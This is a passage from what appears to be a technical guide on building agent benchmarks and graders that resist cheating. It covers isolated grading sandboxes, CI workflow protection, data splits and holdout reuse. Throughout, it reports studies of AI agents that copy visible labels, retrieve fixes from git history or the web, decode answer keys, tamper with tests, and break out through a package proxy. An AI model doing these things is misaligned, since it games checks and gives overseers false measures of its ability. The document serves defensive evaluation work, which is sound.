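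Any failure during grading should count against the submission or void the run. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, give zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long. When Houlamy and colleagues compared two graders on the same work, five of the 18 disagreements arose because the original grader counted crashed tests as passed.

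Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps the files from every attempt, so its maintainers can correct a faulty grader and rescore old attempts without paying for new agent runs.

### Harbor's separate sandbox

Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks in containers, from the team behind Terminal-Bench. By default its grader runs in the agent's container, where it sees the agent's working folder, installed tools and environment variables. On 15 May 2026, Harbor (2026) introduced a separate sandbox for grading, which a task turns on in its settings file, task.toml. The lender's version might look like this:

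```toml
artifacts = ["/app/scorecard.json"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"

[verifier.environment]
cpus = 1
memory_mb = 2048
network_mode = "no-network"
```

The first line specifies the file to transfer from the agent's sandbox to the grader. The next setting runs the grader in a separate environment, and the last block limits the grader's processor, memory and network. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the harness builds the grader's image from the task's tests folder, so the agent's container never needs to hold evaluate.py or test.csv. The transferred scorecard keeps the same path it had in the agent's sandbox.

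Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a guide written for version 0.7.1, warns that if the list of files for the grader comes below the verifier heading, Harbor drops the list without an error and the grader receives nothing. Running a known good solution through the whole handoff exposes this mistake immediately.

Harbor also copies everything in the /logs/artifacts folder, whether or not the task lists it, so the grader should open only the files it expects. Harbor's *Artifact Collection* describes collection as "best-effort". If a file is missing, Harbor records this in a manifest and continues, so evaluate.py has to treat a missing scorecard as a failure.

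The agent and the grader can have different network rules. Harbor's *Network Policy* gives an example where the agent can reach a package index and its model provider, while the grader has no network access. If the chosen container service can't enforce a rule, Harbor doesn't run the task, which is much better than running it with weaker protection.

Harbor lists two constraints. The grader can check only copied files, not a running process, and the task must have the agent write whatever the grader needs to a declared path. These constraints aren't a problem for the lender's task, because a scorecard is a file. A task that asks the agent to set up a working web server is harder to check this way, because the server stops running when its container is removed.

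For such tasks, Harbor can take a snapshot before shutdown, for example by exporting a database to a file. If the database ran in the agent's own container, the agent controlled it, so the export deserves no more trust than anything else the agent submits. If it ran in a second container that the agent could reach only over the network, Harbor stops the agent's container before collecting the file. The file can then be trusted as long as the agent never ran code in the second container. In tasks with several stages, this guarantee applies only to the last stage, because the agent's container keeps running between stages.

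### Tasks that end in a plain answer

Separation is simplest when the grader never runs anything the agent made. In *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), agents judge whether a known vulnerability in a third-party library affects a given software project. The agent answers "affected" or "not affected" and, if it answers "not affected", picks one of four reasons. It also writes an explanation for human readers, but the score depends only on the labels.

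The agent works in a container with the project's source code. The correct labels for the 75 cases stay outside the container, and there are no tests to tamper with. Shi and colleagues also removed the repository's history, which might have shown how the maintainers responded to the vulnerability. The agent fails a case if it gives an answer outside the permitted labels or runs past ten minutes. It may search the web, because the security experts who labelled the cases wrote the answers themselves rather than taking them from a public source. However, Shi and colleagues have published the benchmark's code and data, so future searches may turn up the answers.

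They report no attacks on the design, so the case for it rests on letting only one or two labels from a fixed list cross the boundary. The design therefore works only for tasks whose answers take that form. The lender's scorecard has a similar limit. An agent can use the ratio of debt to income only if the builder has already put that ratio on the list of inputs.

### Grading code that has to run

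If the lender accepts any kind of classifier, the grader has to run the agent's code to get predictions, so a fresh sandbox stays clean only until that code starts. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which the grader ran in a separate, clean container and was repeatedly hardened. The strongest attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks, where the grader computed its verdict alongside the agent's code.

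The remedy is to run the agent's code in a sandbox that holds no answers and to grade its output in a separate process outside the sandbox, which does hold them. For the lender, the outside process sends the classifier the 1,000 test loans without their outcomes, and the classifier returns its predictions. The outside process checks that each loan has exactly one prediction, either "repaid" or "defaulted", then compares the predictions with the outcomes.

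Code that takes over the inner sandbox can return any predictions, but it can't copy the outcomes because the sandbox doesn't contain them. It also can't report an accuracy of 100%, because the outside process accepts only predictions. The inner sandbox has no network access and the harness destroys it afterwards, so the test loans don't get back to the agent.

Houlamy and colleagues built this design into a framework called SplitBench. In one of their tasks, the agent adds a feature to a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The original test ran the expression and checked the result in the same program. In SplitBench, the inner sandbox runs the expression and returns a value, and only the outside process has the expected answer, "ace". A message from the sandbox that all tests passed has no effect on the tests of the new feature.

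Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a new inner sandbox. The reason is a Terminal-Bench task in which one program must work in both Python and C. The original grader runs the Python test first, and the program can use that run to replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. With a separate sandbox for each test, the replacement is gone before the C test begins.

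AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to use a separate grading environment, at a median cost of about $10 per task. On the same submitted files, the converted and original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the original grader ran tests that the agent had changed to fit its own code, or tests the agent had added that didn't compile. Moving the grader to a separate environment therefore changed few honest results.

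During conversion, the original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected its attacks, so the 230 is the more informative figure. A later campaign used an attacking agent that could read all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts, or 75%. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks, five used answers that were already public, three faked the feature and one exploited an error in the conversion. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, though the attacker had instructions not to try to escape its container.

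The three fakes show a limit of comparing outputs. In one, the task was to add certain statistics to a software library, but the submission forwarded the tests' calls to another library that already computed them. Because the outputs were correct, only a stricter requirement or a person reading the code would catch this.

A version that needs fewer resources keeps everything in one grading container but runs the submitted code under an unprivileged account. In *Multi-step SWE*, this account can't read the expected outputs or write the score, and the grader stops the agent's processes before it computes the result. Harbor added a similar tool in late 2026. Only file permissions and the kernel then separate the agent's code from the answers, but this is still far better than running the code in the grader's own process.

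If speed counts towards the score, the outside process should also do the timing, from the moment it sends the input until the complete answer arrives. This includes the time needed to start the program and pass data back and forth. If that overhead varies by 0.1 seconds and the job takes 0.2 seconds, a 10% improvement saves only 0.02 seconds, which is too little to detect. If the builder enlarges the job to 20 seconds, the same improvement saves 2 seconds and is easy to detect. The inputs should also be new for each timed run, or the program could reuse stored answers. SplitBench excludes tasks with a speed target.

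Submitted code often also needs extra libraries. Harbor's conversion guide allows a plain list of package names and versions but never an installation script, because the script would run with the grader's permissions. Packages can run their own code during installation, so the builder should install them in the inner sandbox.

### The same separation in a software project

Most software projects already have a grader of this kind. In continuous integration, a server runs the project's tests on every proposed change and reports whether they passed. When an agent writes the change, the usual setup has the same weakness as the lender's folder, because the tests and the instructions for running them are in the repository the agent edits.

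On GitHub, those instructions are workflow files. When a proposed change, called a pull request, triggers a workflow in the ordinary way, GitHub uses the version of the file that includes the proposed change. An agent that edits the workflow therefore edits the check on its own work. GitHub can also start a second workflow when the first one finishes, and it takes that second file from the repository's default branch, which the project can protect against direct edits. This makes it possible to divide the work:

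- The first job builds and runs the submitted code. It has a read-only token and no passwords or keys, and it saves the program's outputs as files.
- The second job uses the workflow file from the protected branch and never runs the submitted code. It reads the saved outputs as data, compares them with expected values and reports the verdict with its own credential.

The agent should work under its own account, without administrator rights, and propose changes from a fork, its own copy of the repository. By default, GitHub gives workflows triggered from a fork a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. The project should also accept a passing verdict only from the second job's own registered app. Otherwise, another workflow with permission to write results could report a pass under the same name.

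Comparing every output in this way would be too much work for a project with thousands of existing tests. SplitBench uses a compromise that suits ordinary projects too. In 87 of its 112 conversions from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, it compares values itself for the feature that the agent had to add. For regression tests, which check that old features still work, it accepts the test runner's own report. A forged report can therefore hide damage to an old feature, but it can't by itself make the new feature pass.

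Agents also sometimes need to change tests, since new features need new ones. A project can allow this and still require a person's approval. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of the repository to named people, and a branch rule can block changes to those parts until an owner approves them. The file should cover the tests, the test runner's settings, the workflow files, the dependency lists and CODEOWNERS itself. GitHub takes the owners from the branch that will receive the change, so editing CODEOWNERS in a pull request doesn't change who must approve it. The project should also cancel an approval when new edits arrive, because otherwise the agent could change a test after the owner has approved it.

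The machines that run these jobs need the same protection as any other grader. GitHub's standard hosted machines are new for each job, but a company's own machine may keep files and processes from one job to the next. A company that uses its own machines should run each job in a new virtual machine and delete that virtual machine afterwards.

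## Keeping test data and answers out of the agent's reach

A clean grading sandbox does not protect the grade if the agent's own folder contains a copy of test.csv. The builder therefore has to decide which data the agent may see, then search for other places where the agent could find the answers.

### Three sets of loans

The usual solution is to split the data into three sets. The agent can use the training set however it likes. Its score on a public set gives it feedback while it works. Its final score comes from a private set, whose outcomes it never sees.

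The lender already has train.csv and test.csv. If train.csv holds 5,000 loans, the builder can move 500 of them to a new file, public.csv, and store the files like this:

| File | Contents | Where it lives | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| train.csv | 4,500 loans with outcomes | The agent's sandbox | The agent and any code it runs |
| public.csv | 500 loans with outcomes | A grading service outside the agent's sandbox | The grading service, which tells the agent only the accuracy |
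| test.csv | 1,000 loans with outcomes | Storage that only the final grader can open | The final grader |

The agent keeps its read-only copy of evaluate.py, partly because an agent that can read the grader sometimes finds bugs in it. If the agent wants to study individual mistakes, it can set aside some loans from train.csv.

A random split can still leak answers. If a borrower has one loan in train.csv and another in test.csv, the model may recognise the borrower, so all of a borrower's loans belong in the same set. A column can also leak test outcomes indirectly. If someone computed each postcode's default rate from all 6,000 loans, the builder should recompute it from train.csv alone. The builder should also check whether any older model the agent might start from was trained on the test loans.

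Comparing the agent's public and private scores is a rough check for cheating. At an accuracy of 82%, the difference between scores on 500 public and 1,000 private loans has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points from chance alone. A gap of more than about four points is worth investigating, although an honest agent can also produce a small gap by keeping whatever raised its public score over many rounds.

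### What agents do with visible labels

Many projects leave the labels (the correct answers) for the public set in the agent's folder. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, tested what happens when a user then keeps asking for a higher public score. They split 1,000 records from a census dataset into 600 for training, 200 for the public set and 200 for the private set. The agent could read the training and public records with their labels. In each round it rewrote a script that trains a classifier, and the harness ran the script, reported the public accuracy and asked for an improvement. A run ended after ten rounds or at a perfect public score.

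GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs each. All ten runs reached 100% on the public set, but mean accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the labels as a shortcut in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

The set-up encouraged this, because the prompt stated that the evaluation file contained the labels and didn't forbid using them. The feedback also included a target of 95%. Judging by the private scores, honest work probably couldn't reach it. But users do set such targets, often without knowing what is achievable.

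The larger main study used 34 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, covering tables, text and images. Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times, with up to 30 rounds each time, for a total of 1,326 runs. The agent exploited the public labels at least once in 403 runs (30%). This happened on all 34 tasks and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs instead of 403, but the smaller number fits its other results. The reported rates of 61.0% for 408 GPT runs and 27.3% for 510 Claude runs work out to about 388 runs, and the remaining models rarely exploited the labels. The judge, GPT-5.4, probably missed some cases. When Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human annotations on 214 rounds, it had missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms.

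GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions, while Claude models more often added the public examples to the training data. A model that copies outcomes has learned nothing from them that would help the lender assess new applicants. A model that trains on 500 extra loans may be slightly better at assessing them, but its public score no longer measures how good it is.

More capable agents exploited the labels more often. To measure capability, Chen and colleagues ranked the agents on each task by their best private score, scaled the ranks from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and averaged them over the tasks. They then compared the agents' rankings on capability and exploitation using Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30.

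However, thirteen models from four families are weak evidence for a general rule. DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models rarely exploited the labels, but they are also the oldest in the study, so the correlation may partly reflect how developers train newer models. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute found no clear link of this kind in its cybersecurity tests and attributes much of the difference between models to training techniques, including alignment training.

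Chen and colleagues also varied how hard the simulated user pushed. Four agents attempted three tasks once at each level, which gives 12 runs per row:

| Tone of the feedback | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Mean round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Demanding (used in the main study) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

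Agents started exploiting earlier as the user applied more pressure, but this trend reversed when the user became abusive. With only 12 runs in each row, the reversal could easily be chance. Pressure didn't lead to better models, since the agents' private results ranked highest under friendly feedback.

An explicit prohibition had the largest effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels at some point. With an instruction not to use the labels "for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction", one run in 12 exploited them (8.3%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.2% to 38%, so the instruction clearly helps but may fail more than 8.3% of the time.

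Softer wording was much less effective. Agents told to treat the public labels as part of a held-out test still exploited them in nine of 12 runs. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it shouldn't train on the labels, then copied them into its submission. It scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.01 on the private one.

The lender should include the prohibition and keep public.csv in the grading service. An agent that never receives the labels can't copy them or train on them, though it can still learn a little about them from repeated scores.

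### Answers the model already knows

A model may have learned the test data during training, and moving files or sandboxing the agent can't remove that knowledge. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

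Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, separated this kind of leakage from leakage during a run. They removed all later history from the agents' containers and tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 real repairs in nine programming languages. A panel of three language models read the logs and classified each shortcut by its source. With the network off, no attempt to get the fix from the web or the local history succeeded. By the panel's count, agents still successfully used remembered code in 23% to 34% of runs.

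Those last figures are rough, because it is hard to tell whether an agent remembered a fix or worked it out. Ludwig and colleagues checked 100 of one model's network-off runs by hand. They found successful shortcuts in 24 runs and the panel found them in 30, but the two agreed on only 70 of the 100.

Researchers disagree about whether recall is cheating. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut if the agent acts on remembered code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts it as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. Gui's view makes sense for someone who just wants a bug fixed. But remembered fixes inflate a score that is supposed to predict how a model will handle new bugs.

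The lender can fix this by using test data that the model can't have seen, either because it is unpublished or because it is newer than the training data. The lender's own loans probably qualify, but a well-known public credit dataset wouldn't. The lender should also keep test loans out of the run logs if anyone might later train a model on those logs.

Leakage during a run can also become a training problem, because reinforcement learning rewards an answer the agent found as much as one it worked out. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this risk for task images that still contained the later fixes. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports that a model in training gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The model had been finding the solutions in the repository history.

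### Where else the answers can be

Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, stores a project's history alongside its current files. Benchmarks of past bugs usually copy a whole project and reset it to the version just before the fix, but the fix can remain in the stored history. Gui explains that deleting the branch that leads to a later version leaves the version itself in Git until a separate clean-up removes it.

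Using private code doesn't solve this problem. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* audits a benchmark that Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, built from its own codebase. Of 339 runs, 49 used the known solution, and 32 of those reused it directly. Most found it through Git, and 12 also searched GitHub. When the company removed the later Git history, blocked GitHub and repeated the runs, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth place, so leakage had changed which agent looked best.

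The public web is a larger source of answers, because it holds copies that the builder doesn't control. NIST reports agents fetching walkthroughs for hacking puzzles, and Adams and colleagues saw agents search web archives and other code-hosting sites after Poolside blocked GitHub. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that found a mirror of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference fix. A list of blocked sites can't cover every copy, so it is safer to block everything except the few addresses that the task needs.

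Even encoding the published answers may not keep them from an agent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then looked for the answer key online. It found and decoded the answers in two runs and failed in 16 others.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much finding benchmark material through search helps agents answer medical questions. It distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that give both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, an agent retrieved answers for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 97% of those right. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised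 overall scores by at most 4%, presumably because the agent could have answered many of those questions without it.

Package registries, the services from which programs download software libraries, are easy to overlook. If the task is to repair a library, a later release of that library contains the repair. An agent with access to the registry can therefore download the answer, unless the builder serves a copy of the registry that is frozen at the date of the task or leaves out the library under repair. The software that connects the agent to the registry can also have flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported that models whose network access during a test was limited to a package proxy broke out through a flaw in the proxy and obtained the test solutions.

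Finally, old result files, caches, backups and newer copies of a program on the sandbox's own disk can all reveal a solution. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug with a copy of the program that was newer than the fix. The bug didn't appear, so the agent concluded that a fix existed and went looking for it. In the lender's case, the worst thing to leave on the disk would be a password to the database that test.csv came from.

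Closing all these routes stops agents from succeeding, but many still try. Gui ran eight models on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, without access to a network or the projects' later history. Nearly every model searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui counts some actions that can have innocent reasons, such as listing installed libraries, so the results are better evidence of a tendency than of an exact rate. The builder should log blocked attempts, since they use up the agent's time and may point to a route that is still open.

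### Cursor's stricter harness

The best-known estimate of how much these leaks inflate scores comes from Cursor, which used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro without showing it which had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the repository history in 9%.

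Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because its own model, Composer 2.5, competes with Claude. But Composer's pass rate fell more than Claude's, which makes it less likely that Cursor tilted the comparison in its favour. A bigger weakness is that Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model. This affects the 63% figure, which depends on that model's judgement, but not the fall in pass rates.

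If Opus retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, those account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet it lost only 14.1 points in the stricter harness. It apparently still solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, by working out the fixes or remembering them. The 14.1-point drop is therefore a better guide than the 63% to how much retrieval raised its score.

The effect also varies by model and set-up. On SWE-bench Pro, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points and GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting lost 3.4. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. That may help explain why Gui, who ran Opus 4.8 as a baseline, didn't see it make any attempt that clearly counted as cheating. Gui's agents also had no network and could only read the code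 and propose a plan, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Does cutting the network hurt honest work?

Some of the lost points may have come from legitimate help. An agent without network access can't read documentation or install a missing library, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) rejects a complete block for this reason. Its harness instead blocks commands that combine a link to the repository with a download tool. This keeps the rest of the web available, but the filter only catches patterns its designers anticipated. MIRI reports that agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

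Blocking GitHub caused practical problems for Poolside. The agent's set-up and the grader both needed to download software from GitHub, and agents had good reasons to read the source code of other libraries.

The experiment by Ludwig and colleagues gives some idea of how large the drawback is, because it varied network access and instructions separately. It used SWE-bench Multilingual and the longer tasks of DeepSWE. One version of the prompt told agents to write an original solution and not to look for the existing one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this cut the share of runs with an attempted shortcut from 59–91% to 9–14%.

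Among agents with that instruction, turning off the network changed the pass rate by between −1.2 and +5.0 points across the three models and two benchmarks, so honest agents lost little or nothing. Without the instruction, turning off the network lowered the models' pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual by 9.4 to 12.7 points, so most of that drop probably came from losing ready-made answers. However, the containers already held the software the tasks needed. Agents would lose much more on a task that includes setting up its own environment.

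The instruction also worked well with the network on. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 87.7% of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks under the ordinary prompt, 75.3% with the instruction and 75.1% with the network off instead. Because two independent methods gave nearly the same figure, it is more believable as a measure of what the model can do without looking up the fix. Ludwig and colleagues still regard the instruction as an addition to isolation, not a replacement, and Poolside's similar instruction reduced cheating in one model without ending it.

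### Sealing the sandbox

The order of the steps matters, because software is easiest to install before the network goes off. For a task based on a code repository, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Decide what the score should measure.** The builder writes down which sources the agent may use, and puts the same rules in the prompt.
2. **Install everything first.** The builder prepares the sandbox's image with the libraries and documentation the task needs, at versions from before the fix.
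3. **Replace the history.** The builder copies the starting files into a new repository with one initial version. If the agent needs the earlier history, the builder keeps the versions up to the starting point and permanently removes everything later, including links to the original repository.
4. **Store the original elsewhere.** The full history, the reference solution and the private data stay outside the agent's sandbox until grading.
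5. **Close the network.** The harness blocks all outgoing connections, then allows only the addresses on a short list, such as the model provider and a frozen package registry.
6. **Search for the answers.** The builder takes a few distinctive lines from the reference solution and searches the whole image for them, including compressed files and the repository history.
7. **Test both directions.** From the agent's account, the builder checks that forbidden files and sites are out of reach, then confirms that a known good solution still builds and passes.

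Several projects use parts of this procedure. *CodeLift* (2026), a study of training methods for coding agents, turned off the network and replaced the history with one initial version for every method it compared, so that none had an advantage. Cursor's harness restores the original history only when it scores the work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does the same in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, but keeps the original history in the agent's container under an inconspicuous name. This protects less than step 4, since Gui saw agents search the whole disk. CAIS also blocks a list of GitHub addresses and acknowledges that stronger models may find other ways around its fixes.

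Step 3 allows either a single version of the code or its full earlier history. A single version is simpler and leaves less to check, but the earlier history is more realistic because engineers often read old changes to learn why the code looks as it does. Superconductor kept the earlier history, and its audit of the repeated runs found no trace of the later solutions.

The lender needs fewer steps because its answers are rows in a table. The builder can search the agent's sandbox for the ID numbers of 20 test loans and should find none. The agent doesn't need access to the loan database, and the harness can install every library in advance.

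### When looking it up is part of the job

Engineers routinely look things up, and an agent that refused to would be worse at the job. If a company asks an agent to repair a bug in an open-source library and the maintainers have already published a fix, the agent should find and use it. The same search spoils a benchmark, because the benchmark uses the old bug to test whether the agent could repair one that nobody has fixed.

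A useful rule is to give the agent only information that would exist when someone uses the system for real. This excludes the outcome of a loan, since the lender has to decide before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. It allows documentation for a machine-learning library and the history of a project up to the day of the task. Gui applies a similar rule to code, allowing agents to use the repository and the history that produced it, but not later information or anything that contains the answer.

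It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has cheated. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, an agent that had to reproduce a rendered image found a small, well-known rendering program on its author's website and took ideas from it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since relating a problem to one that somebody has already solved is a normal engineering skill. Borrowing those ideas would be harder to defend if the task were meant to test whether the agent could devise the method itself.

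If both abilities matter, the builder can run the same tasks with and without access to the web and history, and report the two scores separately. Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 Max would then be 87.1% with access and 73.0% without it. A company choosing an agent for maintenance work might care more about the higher score if other people have already fixed the same bugs it has.

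## Limiting how often the held-out score is consulted

Even when the agent can't read test.csv, the scores computed from it reveal a little about its contents. If a harness scores 100 versions of the classifier and keeps the best, that version's score is partly due to luck and tends to overstate its accuracy on new data.

### How much luck the best score contains

A version's true accuracy p is the share of loans it would get right if the supply of loans were unlimited. On a test set of n loans, its measured accuracy varies around p with a standard error of

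σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 points. A single version scored once is about as likely to score too high as too low, so its score is right on average.

Now suppose the agent produces k versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score is roughly 80% plus σ times a random draw Z from the standard normal distribution. On average, the highest score is

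80% + σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)]

The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten independent standard normal draws and 2.51 for 100. The best of ten versions therefore scores about 1.9 points too high, and the best of 100 about 3.2 points, although all the versions are equally good. The bias grows slowly because the expected maximum for k draws can't exceed √(2 ln k).

This calculation assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. Two independent versions with 80% accuracy would disagree, one right and the other wrong, on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the loans, or 320 of the 1,000. An agent that keeps editing the same train.py produces versions that are much more alike. An easy set of loans raises all their scores together, without favoring any of them. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Versions that disagree on only 32 loans have a correlation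 of 0.9, which cuts the bias to about a third.

| Versions tried | Expected maximum of Z | Inflation if versions are independent | Inflation if any two disagree on 32 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are so alike that a test set can be reused more times than the theory for independent models predicts. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias from picking the highest-scoring version, since a clearly better version can score highest without luck.

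A loop that builds on its own winners has a further problem, which *AutoLR* (2026) calls the "KEEP ratchet". Suppose a version with a true accuracy of 80% scores 83% by luck and becomes the new baseline. All later work then starts from an edit that achieved nothing. A version with a true accuracy of 82% will probably lose to this baseline, because it would also need luck to reach 83%.

### What a final test on fresh data fixes

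The lender can remove the bias by scoring the chosen version once on 1,000 loans that weren't used to choose it. The version's luck on the old loans doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 80% instead of 83.2%.

The new score still has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it will usually fall between 77.5% and 82.5%. Halving that range would take 4,000 loans. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports a similar limit for rankings of language models, where correcting the scores reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

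The lender also has to choose a model before running the final test. If it tests five finalists on the fresh loans and picks the best, up to 1.5 points of bias return. Using a new test set for every decision would avoid this, but few builders have enough data. Two algorithms from 2015 instead limit how much a builder can learn from a single set.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call their method a reusable holdout. The analyst, here the agent, may study the training data freely, but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The builder chooses a threshold T, an amount of random noise and a budget of B corrections. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new model, the algorithm does the following:

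1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than T, plus or minus a little noise, it returns the training answer.
4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with fresh noise added and reduces the budget by one.

If T is 4 points and a model scores 83% on the training set and 81% on the held-out set, the agent is told 83%. It learns only that the two scores are close. If the training score were 90%, the agent would instead get the held-out score with noise added, perhaps 81.4%, and use up one correction. The noise hides the effect of any single loan on the score. Dwork and colleagues take this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them.

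Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the agent has overfitted the training data B times. The number of held-out examples this requires is on the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where m is the number of questions. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the agent can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them need a correction.

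That expression leaves out huge constants. For 100 questions, ten corrections and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence, the full formula requires about 55 million loans. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use, and they chose much looser settings for their own experiment.

That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. When an ordinary held-out set was reused for the final score, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. In a second version, 20 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good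 classifier using Thresholdout.

The false gain of 13 points is about 26 standard errors, far more than picking the best of 100 finished models could produce. It came from combining hundreds of small coincidences, so the table above does not give an upper limit on the false gain when an agent uses held-out scores to decide how to build its model.

Flexible classifiers often score far better on their own training data than on new loans, so almost every question to Thresholdout would use up a correction. The guarantee still holds if the first estimate isn't the training accuracy, so the builder could instead use accuracy on loans set aside from train.csv.

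### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a narrower problem. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and this allows a simpler rule:

1. The grader stores the best score it has released.
2. It scores each new version privately.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed step η, the grader rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, releases it and stores it.
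4. Otherwise, it repeats the stored score.

An agent whose model improves by 0.1 points therefore gets the same reply as one whose model got worse. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the released score can rise at most about 1/η times. A short list of those rises contains everything the agent has learned from the grader.

Blum and Hardt prove that, however the agent chooses its k submissions, the released score is with high probability within an error on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far. They also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √(k/n). With 1,000 loans, going from 100 to 1,000 submissions could roughly triple that error, but it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 6%. However, the bound for 100 submissions is about 23 percentage points before multiplying by its constant,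 which is too loose to help the lender.

A second form of the Ladder calculates the step from the data. It compares the new version with the current best version on each loan and sets the step to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of loans. If the two versions disagree on 32 of 1,000 loans, the step is about 0.6 points, or six loans. A version that corrects 20 mistakes and makes 12 new ones gets a new score because its net gain is eight loans, but one that corrects 18 and makes 14 doesn't, because its net gain is only four. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

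In Blum and Hardt's main experiment, a simulated participant with no knowledge of the task tried to raise its rank using only the scores it received. The labels were random, so its true accuracy stayed at 50%. Its score on an ordinary leaderboard soon rose well above that, while its score on the Ladder showed only a small bias. Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings were almost identical to the originals. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but does not show that they needed it.

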